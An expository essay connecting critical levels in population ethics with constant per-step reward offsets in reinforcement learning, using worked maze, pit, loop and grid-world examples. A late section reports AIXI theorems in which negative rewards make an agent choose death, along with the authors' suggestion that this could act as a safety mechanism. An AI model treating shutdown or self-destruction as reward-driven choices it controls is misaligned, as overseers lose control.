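# Critical-level population axiology and constant per-step rewards in reinforcement learning

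## Background: adding lives to a population and adding steps to an episode

Population ethics is the part of moral philosophy that deals with choices affecting how many people will ever live and who they will be. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a program, called the agent, with numerical rewards. One way to value a population is to add up how well each life in it goes, and the standard way to score an agent's behavior is to add up the rewards it collects at each time-step. In both cases, the choice being assessed can change how many numbers there are to add as well as how large they are, and people have proposed subtracting a constant from every number before adding. Philosophers call this constant a critical level, and in reinforcement learning it is a fixed reward or penalty for every step.

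### Comparing populations of different sizes

Some decisions affect who is born. Greaves's *Population axiology* mentions having another child, funding contraception, and preventing climate change from reducing the number of people the Earth can sustain. Assessing such decisions requires a population axiology, which is a ranking of outcomes from worse to better that includes outcomes with different numbers of people. Whether anyone has a duty to bring about a better outcome is a separate question.

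Population axiologies usually compare populations using a list of welfare levels, one for every person who ever lives. Each level measures lifetime welfare, which is how well a person's life as a whole goes for them. An early death can therefore lower a person's level, but it does not remove that level from the list. *Population Ethics and the Value of Life* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 2005) follows the standard convention of assigning zero to a neutral life, one that is exactly as good for the person as a life without any experiences. A life is worth living if its level is above zero and not worth living if it is below. When two populations are the same size, the position of the zero does not affect which has the higher total welfare, since adding one to everybody's level raises both totals by the same amount. When the sizes differ, the same shift raises the larger population's total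 by more, which may change the ranking.

Three views matter for what follows. Let w₁, …, wₙ be the lifetime welfare levels of the n people in a population, and let w̄ be their average.

| View | Value of the population | Welfare at which an added life makes the whole neither better nor worse |
|---|---|---|
| Total view | w₁ + … + wₙ = n × w̄ | 0 |
| Average view | (w₁ + … + wₙ) / n = w̄ | w̄, the average before the addition |
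| Critical-level view | (w₁ − c) + … + (wₙ − c) = n × (w̄ − c) | c, whatever the population |

The last column gives each view's critical level, which is the welfare at which adding a life leaves the population's value unchanged, assuming that the newcomer doesn't affect anyone else's welfare. Many views have critical levels in this broad sense, but the critical-level view sets the level at a fixed number, c. Adding a life with welfare w then changes the population's value by w − c. If c is positive, adding a life worth living lowers the value when its welfare is below c. Setting c to zero gives the total view.

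*The Axiomatic Approach to Population Ethics* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 2001) compares the three views using a version of an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A parent has a disabled child and limited resources. If the parent spends the resources on the child, the parent's lifetime welfare is 6 and the child's is 5. If the parent has a second child and spends the resources there instead, the welfare levels are 6 for the parent, 0 for the first child and 6 for the second. The total view favors the larger family, 12 to 11, while the average view favors the smaller one, 5.5 to 4. A critical level of 2 also favors the smaller family, since (6 − 2) + (5 − 2) = 7, while (6 − 2) + (0 − 2) + (6 − 2) = 6. The larger family has one more unit of total welfare and one more person, so it is better only if the critical level is below 1.

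Blackorby and colleagues then add Euclid, who is long dead and whose welfare is the same either way. If Euclid's lifetime welfare was 4, the averages are 5 for the small family and 4 for the large one, so the average view favors the small family. If it was −10, the averages are 1/3 and 1/2, and the average view favors the large family. It is hard to see why a parent's choice should depend on Euclid's welfare. The total and critical-level views avoid this problem because Euclid contributes the same amount to both sums, which leaves the comparison unchanged. This property is called existence independence, and it means that people whose existence and welfare are unaffected by the choice make no difference to the ranking.

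### The Repugnant Conclusion and the history of critical levels

The total view implies what Parfit (1984) named the Repugnant Conclusion. For any population of at least ten billion people, however good their lives, a large enough population of people with lives barely worth living would be better, other things being equal. For example, ten billion lives at welfare 100 have a total welfare of one trillion, so more than a trillion lives at welfare 1 would have a higher total.

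Parfit (1986), in *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, pictured the people in the huge population as never suffering but having only "muzak and potatoes". Others had noticed the implication earlier. Arrhenius, in *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision*, lists McTaggart in 1927 and Narveson in 1967 among the sources. But it was Parfit's criticism that led people to look for alternatives to the total view.

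Switching to the average view does not help much, because creating a life that is not worth living can then count as an improvement. If two people have welfare 6 and −14, their average is −4, and adding a third person at −2 raises it. A positive critical level avoids both results. If c is 2, each life at welfare 1 subtracts 1 from the sum, so no number of them can outweigh a population of excellent lives, and the life at −2 subtracts 4.

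Blackorby and colleagues credit the idea of a fixed critical level to Parfit's writings of 1976, 1982 and 1984. In the 1984 book, however, Parfit considered a "Valueless Level" below which lives, although worth living for those who have them, add nothing to the value of the outcome, whereas under the formula in the table, n × (w̄ − c), they reduce it. Parfit (2016), in *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, later distinguished and named the two positions. On the Neutral Critical View, lives between zero and the critical level count for nothing, and on the Negative Critical View, which the formula expresses, they count against the outcome.

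That formula comes from economics. In *Social criteria for evaluating population change*, Blackorby and Donaldson (1984) used social-choice theory, which studies how to combine individual interests into one ranking, to derive a class of criteria they called critical-level generalized utilitarianism from axioms. "Generalized" means that welfare may pass through an increasing function before it is summed, so that a gain to someone badly off can count for more than an equal gain to someone well off. The plain critical-level view omits this function. In *Intertemporal Population Ethics*, Blackorby, Donaldson and Bossert (1995) extended the derivation to cases where birth dates and lengths of life also vary.

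The critical level is the same for every population mainly because of existence independence. Suppose that adding a person with welfare c to some population leaves it exactly as good as before. Everyone else is equally well off with and without the added person, so under existence independence they cannot affect the comparison. Replacing them with any other group would therefore give the same result, which makes c the critical level of every population.

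In the 2005 statement of the result, Blackorby and colleagues combine existence independence with four further axioms:

- It does not matter which person has which level of welfare.
- With the population held constant, making someone better off and nobody worse off is an improvement.
- Small changes in welfare do not produce sudden jumps in the ranking.
- At least one population has a critical level.

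Only the generalized critical-level family satisfies all five axioms. Avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion also requires c to be positive. Someone who instead holds that adding a life worth living is always an improvement, and that adding a life not worth living always makes things worse, gets c = 0 from the same axioms and must accept the Repugnant Conclusion.

A positive critical level also has drawbacks, which its defenders acknowledge. With c at 30, four people at welfare 10 have a combined value of −80, while one person at −30 has a value of −60, so the single miserable life counts as the better outcome. Arrhenius named this kind of result the Sadistic Conclusion. Parfit thought the name unfair but could not see how a view with this implication could be true. Blackorby and colleagues accept the implication to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion while keeping existence independence.

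No choice of critical level removes the difficulty. As Greaves points out, a low level implies something close to the Repugnant Conclusion, that a large enough population of lives just above the level is better than any given population of excellent lives. Raising the level makes more decent lives count as losses. Some philosophers have responded by replacing the single level with a range of levels.

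### Rewards, policies and returns

Reinforcement learning deals with decisions made in sequence. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes the basic loop between an agent and an environment. At each time-step, the agent observes the state of the environment, such as a robot's position in a building, and takes an action, such as turning left. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, a single number that may be negative. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions.

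In the usual setup, a designer writes a reward function that assigns a number to each situation or action, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy to maximize the expected sum of rewards. The sum is an expectation because chance can affect both what the agent does and how the environment responds. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected sum. The designer's intentions affect which policy is optimal only as far as the rewards capture them.

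The sum of rewards is the return, G. If the agent receives rewards r₁, r₂, …, r_T over T time-steps, then

G = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T.

Designers often give later rewards less weight by means of a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γ^(T−1)r_T.

With γ at 0.9, a reward that arrives ten steps later counts for about 35 percent of its face value. One reason for discounting, according to *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), is that a longer delay makes the outcome more uncertain. Another reason is that a reward of 1 at every step, forever, has no finite sum without discounting. With discounting, the sum is 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9.

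The endless case does arise in reinforcement learning, which covers both episodic and continuing tasks. An episodic task breaks into separate runs that each come to an end. Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* gives the examples of plays of a game and trips through a maze. Each episode finishes when the agent reaches a terminal state, and the episode length, T, is the number of time-steps before that happens. Mathematically, one can treat a terminal state as a state that repeats forever with a reward of zero, so nothing after the end changes the return. A continuing task has no natural stopping point.

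In some episodic tasks, a time limit fixes T in advance. In many others, the agent's actions help determine when the episode ends, which is called variable termination. Designers often want to influence the length of such episodes, and a simple way to do so is to add the same constant, called a per-step offset, to the reward at every time-step.

Suppose a robot in a maze gets a reward of 1 for reaching the exit and nothing otherwise, without discounting. A robot that leaves after 20 steps and one that wanders for 1,000 steps first both have a return of 1, so training doesn't favor the quicker route. If the designer adds −0.01 to the reward at every step, the quick robot's return becomes 0.8 and the slow one's −9. A negative offset like this is called a step penalty, and it is meant to make the agent finish sooner. Sutton and Barto describe an example, the Mountain Car problem, in which a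 car too weak to drive straight up a hill has to reach a goal in the least possible time. The reward is −1 at every step until the car gets there, so the undiscounted return is minus the number of steps the car takes.

Balancing a pole calls for the opposite, because a long episode is a success. The pole stands on a cart that moves left and right along a short track, and the episode ends when the pole tips past a critical angle or the cart runs out of track. If every reward were zero, all policies would have a return of zero, including one that let the pole drop at once. Adding 1 at every step makes the return equal to the number of steps the pole stays up, so a policy that manages 5,000 steps scores a hundred times as much as one that manages 50. A positive offset like this is a living reward, though some textbooks use that phrase for an offset of either sign, which hides the difference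 between the two examples. The lecture slides *RL Intro* also distinguish tasks in which the agent should reach a goal as soon as possible from tasks in which it should keep something going for as long as possible.

The robot's designer has to decide whether one more step in the maze should raise or lower the return, much as a population axiology has to determine whether one more life makes an outcome better or worse. In both cases, the number of items in a sum is open to choice, so we need to know how much an extra item must be worth to count as a gain.

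## How a per-step offset acts as a critical level

Under the critical-level view, an extra life counts as a gain only if its welfare is above c. The same rule can apply to time-steps. With rewards in place of welfare levels, an episode with rewards r₁, …, r_T has the value

(r₁ − c) + (r₂ − c) + … + (r_T − c) = G − cT,

where G is the return before any offset. The left side is what a designer gets by adding an offset of −c to the reward at every step. The right side splits the same number into the original return and a charge proportional to the episode's length.

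| Population | Episode |
|---|---|
| A life | A time-step |
| Lifetime welfare, w | Reward, r |
| Population size, n | Episode length, T |
| Total welfare | Return, G |
| People who never exist | Steps that would have followed the end |
| Critical level, c | Minus the per-step offset |

The critical level and the offset have opposite signs because the critical level is a threshold that rewards must exceed, while the offset is added to them. The maze robot's step penalty of −0.01 corresponds to a critical level of 0.01, so any step with an original reward below 0.01 lowers the value of the episode. The living reward of 1 in pole balancing corresponds to a critical level of −1, so even a step with an original reward of −0.5 would raise the value. A living reward is an ordinary design choice in reinforcement learning, but in population ethics a negative critical level means that creating someone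 whose life is not worth living can be an improvement, which Blackorby and colleagues consider unacceptable.

When an agent ends an episode early, the later steps never happen, so they correspond to people who are never born, not to people who die young. Blackorby and colleagues apply critical levels only to whole lives, so the shared formula isn't enough to tell whether critical levels can suitably be applied to single moments.

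### Trading return against length

In *Critical-Set Views, Biographical Identity, and the Long Term*, Thornley compares a population of one person at welfare 5 with a population of three people at welfare 2. If each person is a step and their welfare is its reward, episode A has one step with reward 5 and episode B has three steps with reward 2 each. Subtracting c from each step's reward gives the episodes values of 5 − c and 6 − 3c.

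| Critical level, c | Per-step offset | Value of A | Value of B | Better episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | +1 | 6 | 9 | B |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 6 | B |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | Tie |
| 1 | −1 | 4 | 3 | A |
| 2 | −2 | 3 | 0 | A |
| 4 | −4 | 1 | −6 | A |

The tie comes at 0.5 because B has one more unit of return than A and takes two more steps to get it, which is half a unit per extra step. In general, the longer of two episodes is better exactly when

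(extra return) / (extra steps) > c.

The critical level therefore sets how much return a longer path must add per extra step to be worth taking. In the maze, a step penalty of 0.01 means that a detour of 100 steps is worth taking only if it adds more than 1 to the return before the penalty is subtracted.

B's steps can be worth having even if B is worse than A. At c = 1, each step adds 1 to B's value, so three steps fall short of A's value of 4, but five would exceed it. At c = 2, the steps add nothing, so no number of them can make B as good as A. A positive critical level avoids the Repugnant Conclusion in the same way.

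If chance affects how an episode goes, the agent maximizes the expected return minus c times the expected length. For example, a policy that produces A or B with equal probability has an expected return of 5.5 and an expected length of 2. At c = 4 its value is 5.5 − 8 = −2.5, halfway between 1 and −6.

### Why the formula has this form

There are many conceivable ways to make length count, such as a charge that grows with each step or a division by the number of steps. Two assumptions are enough to rule out everything except G − cT:

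1. If two episodes have the same length, the one with the larger sum of rewards is better, and equal sums make them equally good.
2. There is a number c such that adding a step worth c to any episode leaves it exactly as good as before.

The proof also requires the ranking to be transitive, meaning that if one episode ranks at least as high as a second, and the second ranks at least as high as a third, then the first ranks at least as high as the third.

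Take a short episode with return G₁ and length m, and a long one with return G₂ and length n. Add n − m steps worth c to the short episode. By the second assumption, each addition leaves it as good as it was, so by transitivity the padded episode is exactly as good as the original. The padded episode has the same length as the long one, and the first assumption says to compare their sums. The short episode is therefore at least as good as the long one exactly when

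G₁ + (n − m)c ≥ G₂,

and subtracting nc from both sides gives

G₁ − mc ≥ G₂ − nc.

At c = 4, padding gives episode A rewards of 5, 4 and 4, which sum to 13, compared with 6 for B. This difference of 7 is the same as that between 1 and −6 in the table. At c = 0.5, A's padded rewards are 5, 0.5 and 0.5, which sum to 6 and tie with B.

The proof covers only the ranking of individual episodes. Ranking policies with uncertain outcomes by the expected value of G − cT also requires assuming that gambles between episodes of equal length are ranked by their expected sum of rewards, and that replacing an episode in a gamble with an equally good one leaves the gamble equally good. The first assumption is standard in reinforcement learning.

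Economists use the same padding argument for populations. Trannoy and Weymark (2007), in *Dominance Criteria for Critical-Level Generalized Utilitarianism*, add people at the critical level to the smaller population until the sizes match. They contrast this with the standard method in inequality research, which copies each population until the sizes match. Three copies of A give 5, 5, 5, which beats B by 15 to 6, the same ranking as comparing averages, 5 against 2. Assuming that copying a whole population leaves its value unchanged therefore leads towards averages, while assuming that adding a member at c leaves the value unchanged leads to the critical-level formula.

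The argument relies on both assumptions. The second is close to an axiom called existence of constant critical levels in *Thresholds, critical levels, and generalized sufficientarian principles* (Bossert, Cato and Kamaga, 2021), which traces it to Blackorby and Donaldson's 1984 article. The second assumption isn't enough by itself, because Bossert and colleagues construct rankings that have a constant critical level but give absolute priority to people below a threshold of sufficiency. If the threshold is 3, such a ranking places two people at welfare 3 above one at 1 and another at 100, although the second pair has a far larger sum. The first assumption excludes these rankings. It also excludes the "generalized" versions of the critical-level view. The padding argument still works for those versions, but with transformed welfare levels in place of the originals.

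The second assumption says both that every episode has a critical level and that the level is the same for all episodes. The average view satisfies only the first part. Its critical level is the current average, which is 5 for episode A and 2 for episode B. Principles that Blackorby and colleagues call number-sensitive fall between the average view and a constant critical level, because their critical level depends on the size of the population but not on anyone's welfare. The critical level for adding a second step to an episode could then differ from the level for adding a third. If these were 0 and 3, padding episode A to three steps would give 5, 0, 3, for a total of 8 compared with 6 for B.

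Blackorby and colleagues derive the constant level from existence independence, under which people unaffected by a choice make no difference to the ranking. For an agent in the middle of an episode, the steps already taken are like these unaffected people. Suppose the agent has just had a reward of −10 and can now finish the episode with either A's step or B's three steps. The averages over the full episode are −2.5 and −1, so the average view ranks B's steps higher, although it would rank A's higher without the first step. Under G − cT, the first step changes both values by −10 − c, so it doesn't affect which ranks higher.

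Blackorby and colleagues rely on a related axiom, independence of the utilities of the dead, in the 1995 intertemporal version of their theory. With a principle that satisfies this axiom, we can rank possible futures without knowing how well past people lived. Similarly, an agent that maximizes G − cT can choose between ways of continuing without a record of its earlier rewards, as long as it knows its current state.

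### What fixes the zero

Interpreting a critical level of 4 requires knowing what a reward of zero represents. In population ethics, zero represents a neutral life, and Blackorby and colleagues note that the definitions would have to change if a neutral life were assigned another number. For instance, if the welfare scale were shifted so that a neutral life had welfare 10 instead of 0, a critical level of 4 would become 14, and subtracting it from the new welfare levels would give the same results as before.

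Blackorby and colleagues hold that people who never exist have no welfare level, rather than a level of zero, because they cannot gain or lose anything. For them, a critical level expresses a judgment about which outcome is better overall. In their view, it makes no sense to ask whether existing is better than not existing for the added person.

Episodes differ here, because the steps after the end do have a number, the terminal state's reward of zero. To see what this zero does, suppose instead that every step after the end is worth z, and compare episodes over N steps, where N is at least as long as the longest of them. An episode of length T is followed by N − T steps worth z, so the total is

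G + (N − T)z = Nz + (G − zT).

The term Nz is the same for every episode, so it cannot affect the ranking. Removing it leaves the critical-level formula with z in place of c. Making each step after the end worth 4 therefore has the same effect on the ranking as subtracting 4 from each step before it. Doing both makes the effective critical level 8. More generally, with an offset b on each step before the end and a value z on each step after it, the effective critical level is z − b, and the ranking depends only on this difference.

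Adding a constant to "every reward" can mean adding it at every step up to a fixed horizon, or only at steps before the episode ends. Suppose A earns 5 and ends after one step, with zeros filling the remaining two steps, while B earns 2, 2, 2. B has the higher total by 1. Subtracting 4 from all six numbers gives −7 for A and −6 for B, so B is still higher by 1. Subtracting 4 only from the steps before the end gives 1 for A and −6 for B, so A is higher by 7.

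The blog post *Optimal value function of shifted rewards* shows that, with discounted returns, adding k to every reward raises the value of every state and action by k/(1 − γ) and leaves the best policy unchanged, provided that the terminal state's reward also rises by k. To show what happens otherwise, the post uses an agent that gets 1 at a goal and 0 elsewhere. Subtracting 1 from every reward should give −1 at each step after the goal. But if the program ends the episode at the goal, those steps count as 0, and the agent now has a reason to reach the goal sooner.

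By contrast, changing the unit doesn't affect the ranking of episodes if we rescale the critical level along with the rewards, because multiplying both by a positive number a gives aG − acT = a(G − cT). Rescaling only the rewards can change the ranking. If the rewards in the example become 50 and 20 while c stays at 4, the values are 46 for A and 48 for B, so B ranks higher. Thornley assumes that welfare has the same structure, with a meaningful zero and an arbitrary unit.

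When a program learns a reward function from people's choices, the data can fail to determine where zero lies. In a common method, people look at pairs of short clips of an agent's behavior and choose the one they prefer. Under the usual model, the chance of choosing a clip depends on the difference between the two clips' sums of rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, point out that adding a constant to every reward changes a clip's sum by the constant times the clip's length. If the clips are equally long, the change cancels out, so under this model even unlimited data would fit all offsets equally well. The offset may still affect which policy is best when episodes can differ in length.

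One remedy is to continue the task after the end with zero-reward transitions from the terminal state to itself, as *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes for a similar problem. Comparisons that include these transitions carry information about the offset. Suppose that someone prefers episode A followed by two empty steps to episode B, and that correcting the learned rewards means adding a constant k to each one before the end. The corrected sums are 5 + k for A and 6 + 3k for B. Leaving aside random error in people's choices, the preference implies that k is below −0.5, so the person's critical level is above 0.5.

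### The charge under discounting

With a discount factor γ, the reward at step t has weight γ^(t−1). If the designer subtracts c from each reward, the charge at that step has the same weight, and the total charge for an episode of length T is

c(1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^(T−1)) = c × (1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ).

The fraction on the right is a discounted length. With γ at 0.9 and c at 4, the charge grows as follows.

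| Episode length | Discounted length | Discounted charge | Undiscounted charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 2.71 | 10.84 | 12 |
| 10 | 6.51 | 26.05 | 40 |
| 50 | 9.95 | 39.79 | 200 |
| No end | 10 | 40 | No finite value |

Without discounting, the total offset grows without limit as an episode gets longer. A discount factor γ limits the total to at most c/(1 − γ), where c is the offset per step, and most of that total comes from the early steps.

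With discounting, the critical level of an added step is still c. Adding a step with reward r to the end of an episode of length T changes the episode's value by γ^T(r − c), which is positive whenever r > c. But discounting changes how much the step matters, and so changes comparisons between whole episodes. In the example, B's discounted return is 2 × 2.71 = 5.42, which is 0.42 more than A's, and its discounted length is 1.71 greater, so the two episodes tie at c ≈ 0.25 instead of c = 0.5.

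Discounting also limits the total value of a long run of modest steps. If c = 1.7, A is worth 3.3 and each step worth 2 adds 0.3 before discounting. Without discounting, twelve such steps are better than A. With γ at 0.9, even an endless run of them is worth only 0.3 × 10 = 3, which is less than A, although each step is above the critical level and improves the episode.

Population ethics mostly rejects discounting of this kind. Blackorby and colleagues found in 1995 that their framework rules out social discounting. They later explained that the same person might be born earlier in one outcome than in another. If everyone is equally well off in both, the outcomes should be equally good, but discounting would make the birth date matter. *Birth-date dependent population ethics* (1997) relaxes this requirement so that birth dates can count, and derives critical-level principles that depend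 on them. Adding a condition called stationarity leads to geometric discounting, in which weights fall by a constant factor each period, as the powers of γ do each time-step.

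## Why a constant offset changes the best policy when the agent can end the episode

An agent chooses a policy, and chance then helps determine which episode follows, so the effect of an offset on the best policy depends on expected values. Let J be a policy's expected return before any offset, and let L be its expected episode length, which for now we assume is finite. With an offset of k per step, the policy's undiscounted value is

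J + kL.

The gap between two policies is then

(J₁ − J₂) + k(L₁ − L₂).

If the two policies have the same expected length, the second term is zero and the offset doesn't change the gap. Otherwise, suppose that policy 1 takes longer. The gap is zero when k = −(J₁ − J₂)/(L₁ − L₂). Policy 1 is better at any larger offset, and policy 2 is better at any smaller one. The ranking of all policies therefore stays the same at every offset only if they all have the same expected length. Since the critical level c is −k, the two policies swap ranks when c equals policy 1's extra return per extra step, just as for single episodes.

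A graph makes the pattern easier to see. With k on the horizontal axis, each policy's value is a straight line whose slope is its expected length. As k rises, steeper lines overtake flatter ones, so a higher offset never makes the best policy shorter. To prove this, suppose that policy 1 is best at k₁ and policy 2 is best at a larger offset, k₂. Then

J₁ + k₁L₁ ≥ J₂ + k₁L₂ and J₂ + k₂L₂ ≥ J₁ + k₂L₁.

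Adding the two inequalities and canceling gives (k₂ − k₁)(L₂ − L₁) ≥ 0, so L₂ is at least as large as L₁.

De Asis, Elsayed and He (2026) note in *Extending Differential Temporal Difference Methods for Episodic Problems* that if we subtract a large enough constant from every reward, the best policy is to end the episode as quickly as possible, and if we add a large enough constant, the best policy is to delay the end. With discounting, the same argument applies to the expected discounted length of the episode.

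### Tasks in which an offset makes no difference

If every episode lasts exactly N steps whatever the agent does, an offset of k adds kN to the value of every policy, or k(1 − γ^N)/(1 − γ) with discounting. A time limit alone doesn't guarantee this, because the agent may still be able to end the episode early by reaching a goal or crashing. But if every episode lasts between 1 and N steps, the offset changes the difference between two policies' undiscounted values by at most |k|(N − 1).

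A constant offset also leaves the best policy unchanged when episode lengths vary, provided that the agent has no influence over them. If every step has a 1 percent chance of being the last, whatever the state or action, the expected length is 100 steps under any policy. An offset of k per step then adds 100k to every policy's expected return.

Adding a constant k to every reward also leaves the best policy unchanged in continuing tasks with discounting, since every policy gains the same k/(1 − γ). This holds only if every reward gets the constant. In an exercise in *RL theory II*, Haeusler (2013) asks about raising only the highest reward, which can change the best policy. With γ at 0.9, a path that gives a reward of 10 once and then nothing is worth 10, while a path that gives 2 at every step forever is worth 20. Adding 15 to the single reward of 10 makes the first path better, at 25 to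 20, whereas adding 15 to every reward would raise both totals by 150 and keep the second path better.

A designer can sometimes turn an episodic task into a continuing one. In *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025) trained simulated walking robots on tasks where a fall incurs a penalty of 10 and returns the robot to a starting position, and rewards after the reset still count. Because a fall doesn't stop the rewards, a constant offset doesn't make falling more or less attractive. Wan and colleagues note that a common offset does change the problem in episodic tasks.

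### A distant goal, a nearby pit and an endless loop

Suppose an agent can walk to a goal in 21 steps for a reward of 10, or jump into a pit in one step for a reward of −10. All other rewards are zero and there is no discounting. If we subtract c from the reward at every step, the total reward is 10 − 21c for walking to the goal and −10 − c for jumping into the pit.

| Step penalty, c | Value of the goal | Value of the pit | Better choice |
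|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | −10 | Goal |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −10.5 | Goal |
| 1 | −11 | −11 | Tie |
| 2 | −32 | −12 | Pit |

Before the penalty, the goal brings 20 more units of return than the pit but takes 20 more steps, so the pit becomes better once c exceeds (10 + 10)/(21 − 1) = 1. A designer might choose a penalty of 2 per step to make the agent hurry, and this would work if the goal were the only way to end the episode. With the pit available, the agent does better by entering it, because that ends the penalties sooner.

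The same arithmetic produces Arrhenius's Sadistic Conclusion, in which a positive critical level ranks one miserable life above several lives worth living. Here the pit episode has one step at −10, while the goal episode has twenty steps at 0 and one at 10. At c = 2, each of the twenty neutral steps counts as −2, for a total loss of 40, which is more than the 20-point difference between the goal and pit rewards.

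A living reward can cause the opposite problem. Let γ be 0.9, and suppose the agent stands next to a goal and gets a living reward of 1 at every step. If it walks in circles forever, its return is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If it enters a goal worth g, its return is g + 1, including the living reward for that last step. The agent therefore stays away from any goal worth less than 9. Waiting before entering doesn't help, because the return from circling for a while and then entering lies between 10 and g + 1.

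With a general living reward k, circling is worth k/(1 − γ) and entering is worth g + k, so the agent avoids the goal when

g < kγ/(1 − γ).

At γ = 0.9 the right side is 9k, and at γ = 0.99 it is 99k. A living reward much smaller than the goal reward can therefore add up to more than the goal reward if the agent discounts the future only slightly. Without discounting, any positive living reward makes circling forever better than reaching a goal with any finite reward.

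### The grid world in Russell and Norvig's textbook

In both examples, the agent fully controls where it goes. When its movements are unreliable, an offset also affects how much risk is worth taking to finish sooner. The chapter *Making Complex Decisions* in the third edition of Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* gives a standard illustration.

The agent moves around a grid four squares wide and three high, starting in the bottom left corner. The top right corner is an exit worth +1, and the square just below it is an exit worth −1. A wall fills the second square of the middle row. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. If the agent hits a wall or the edge, it stays where it is. Every other square gives the same reward, r, and there is no discounting. Because the exits provide the only other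 rewards, r is a per-step offset.

| Per-step reward, r, as printed | Optimal policy |
|---|---|
| Below −1.6284 | Head for the nearest exit, even if it is worth −1 |
| −0.4278 to −0.0850 | Take the shortest route to +1 and accept the risk of slipping into −1 |
| −0.04 | Mostly take the longer, safer route to +1, with a small risk remaining |
| −0.0221 to 0 | Take no risk of entering −1, however long that takes |
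| Above 0 | Never leave |

The printed ranges don't cover every value of r, and the chapter mentions six more optimal policies for other values. A companion exercise in aimacode's *Making Complex Decisions* is to find all the thresholds, with the hint that the value of any fixed policy is linear in r. That linear function is the earlier formula J + kL, with r as k.

Two of the printed thresholds are slightly wrong. Under the best policy, each square's value is r plus the expected value of the next square. Solving these equations, one per square, confirms −0.0850 and −0.0221 but gives −1.6497 instead of −1.6284 and −0.4526 instead of −0.4278.

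When r falls below the threshold of −0.4526, the best action in the bottom right corner changes from going left to going up, towards the −1 exit directly above. Going up gives the agent a 0.8 chance of entering the exit and a 0.1 chance of moving left, and going left reverses those chances. Either way, it has a 0.1 chance of staying put. Going up is therefore better exactly when the square to the left is worth less than −1, and that square's value falls to −1 when r is −0.4526.

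The textbook's description of the harshest range is correct, but a drawing of the optimal move in each square in Gao's (2021) lecture notes, *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1*, which are based on the same grid, is wrong for this range. It shows an agent next to the −1 exit turning towards +1. At r = −2, for example, turning towards +1 gives an expected total of −3.90, while heading into the −1 exit gives −3.57.

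When the step penalty is small, the agent chooses between a small risk of reaching the −1 exit and a slightly longer journey. From the start, the policy that is optimal at r = −0.04 collects 0.973 from the exits on average and takes 6.68 steps. Its value is 0.973 − 0.04 × 6.68, or about 0.705, which matches the chapter's figure. A policy that never risks the −1 exit always collects 1, but takes 7.68 steps on average. It collects about 0.027 more but takes one more step, so it is better only if the step penalty is below 0.027.

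The printed threshold is −0.0221 because the policy must specify a move for every square, including the bottom right corner, which an agent following either policy from the start never enters. An agent in that corner can avoid all risk by pushing against the bottom edge until it slips left, which takes ten steps on average. Heading left takes an average of 1.1 steps but has a one-in-nine chance of ending in the −1 exit. The slower method is better only if r is above −0.0221.

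Once r is positive, the agent does best by never leaving. In the three squares next to an exit, it must move directly away, and everywhere else it can go in any direction. The return is infinite, so J + kL no longer gives a finite number to compare. The argument with finite lengths applies to policies that are certain to reach a terminal state eventually, which Russell and Norvig call proper. The best policy changes suddenly at zero because, although raising r from −0.001 to 0.001 adds only 0.002 per step, that is enough to outweigh any exit over an endless episode.

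### Death as a reward of zero

The terminal state's reward plays the same role in a more general theory of agents. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) studies AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal reinforcement learner that can learn any computable environment. The probabilities AIXI assigns to the possible next observations can sum to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies, meaning that it makes no more observations and takes no more actions.

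Their Theorem 5 relates this kind of death to a terminal state. For any environment with missing probability, they construct a second one in which that probability leads to a state that repeats forever with zero reward. Every policy has the same value in both environments because the added state contributes only zeros to the return. An agent that maximizes its return therefore acts as if death were worth zero, even if nobody has assigned death a reward.

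Two more theorems concern AIμ, an agent that knows the true environment from the start. Both assume that rewards are bounded and that at least one available action always has a non-zero value.

- Theorem 7 covers non-negative rewards. If an action leads to certain immediate death, the agent won't take it. The action is worth zero, and some other action has a non-zero value, which must be positive because no reward is negative.
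- Theorem 8 covers negative rewards. If an action leads to certain immediate death, the agent will take one that does, because zero is more than it can get by surviving.

The second theorem requires strictly negative rewards. If rewards could also be zero, a safe action might lead only to zero rewards, and its value would equal that of death.

Death has an implicit reward of zero, so an agent with rewards between 0 and 1 treats it as the worst outcome. Subtracting 1 from each reward makes death the best outcome. In this theory, such a shift normally has no effect, because the agent's interaction with the environment never ends and every policy's value changes by the same amount. When death is possible, the shift changes the other rewards but leaves death's implicit reward at zero. In the notation used earlier for steps after the end, z stays at 0 while the offset b changes, so the effective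 critical level, z − b, changes too. Adding an explicit death state and shifting its reward along with the rest would preserve the ranking of policies. In an ordinary episodic task, a correction at the terminal state can do the same.

Martin and colleagues suggest that negative rewards might be a safety mechanism, because an agent that preferred death would destroy itself once it became capable enough, instead of improving itself further. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would itself be a safety risk.

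The theorems don't cover actions that only might be fatal, and for those the sign of the rewards doesn't determine the best policy. An example in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) can be used to calculate the effect of an offset. The agent has a safe action with a reward of 1 and a perilous one with a reward of 2. Each time it chooses the perilous action, it has a one-half chance of dying before it gets the reward. The reward at step t has weight 2^(−t). Always choosing the safe action is worth 1, and always choosing the perilous one is worth 2/3.

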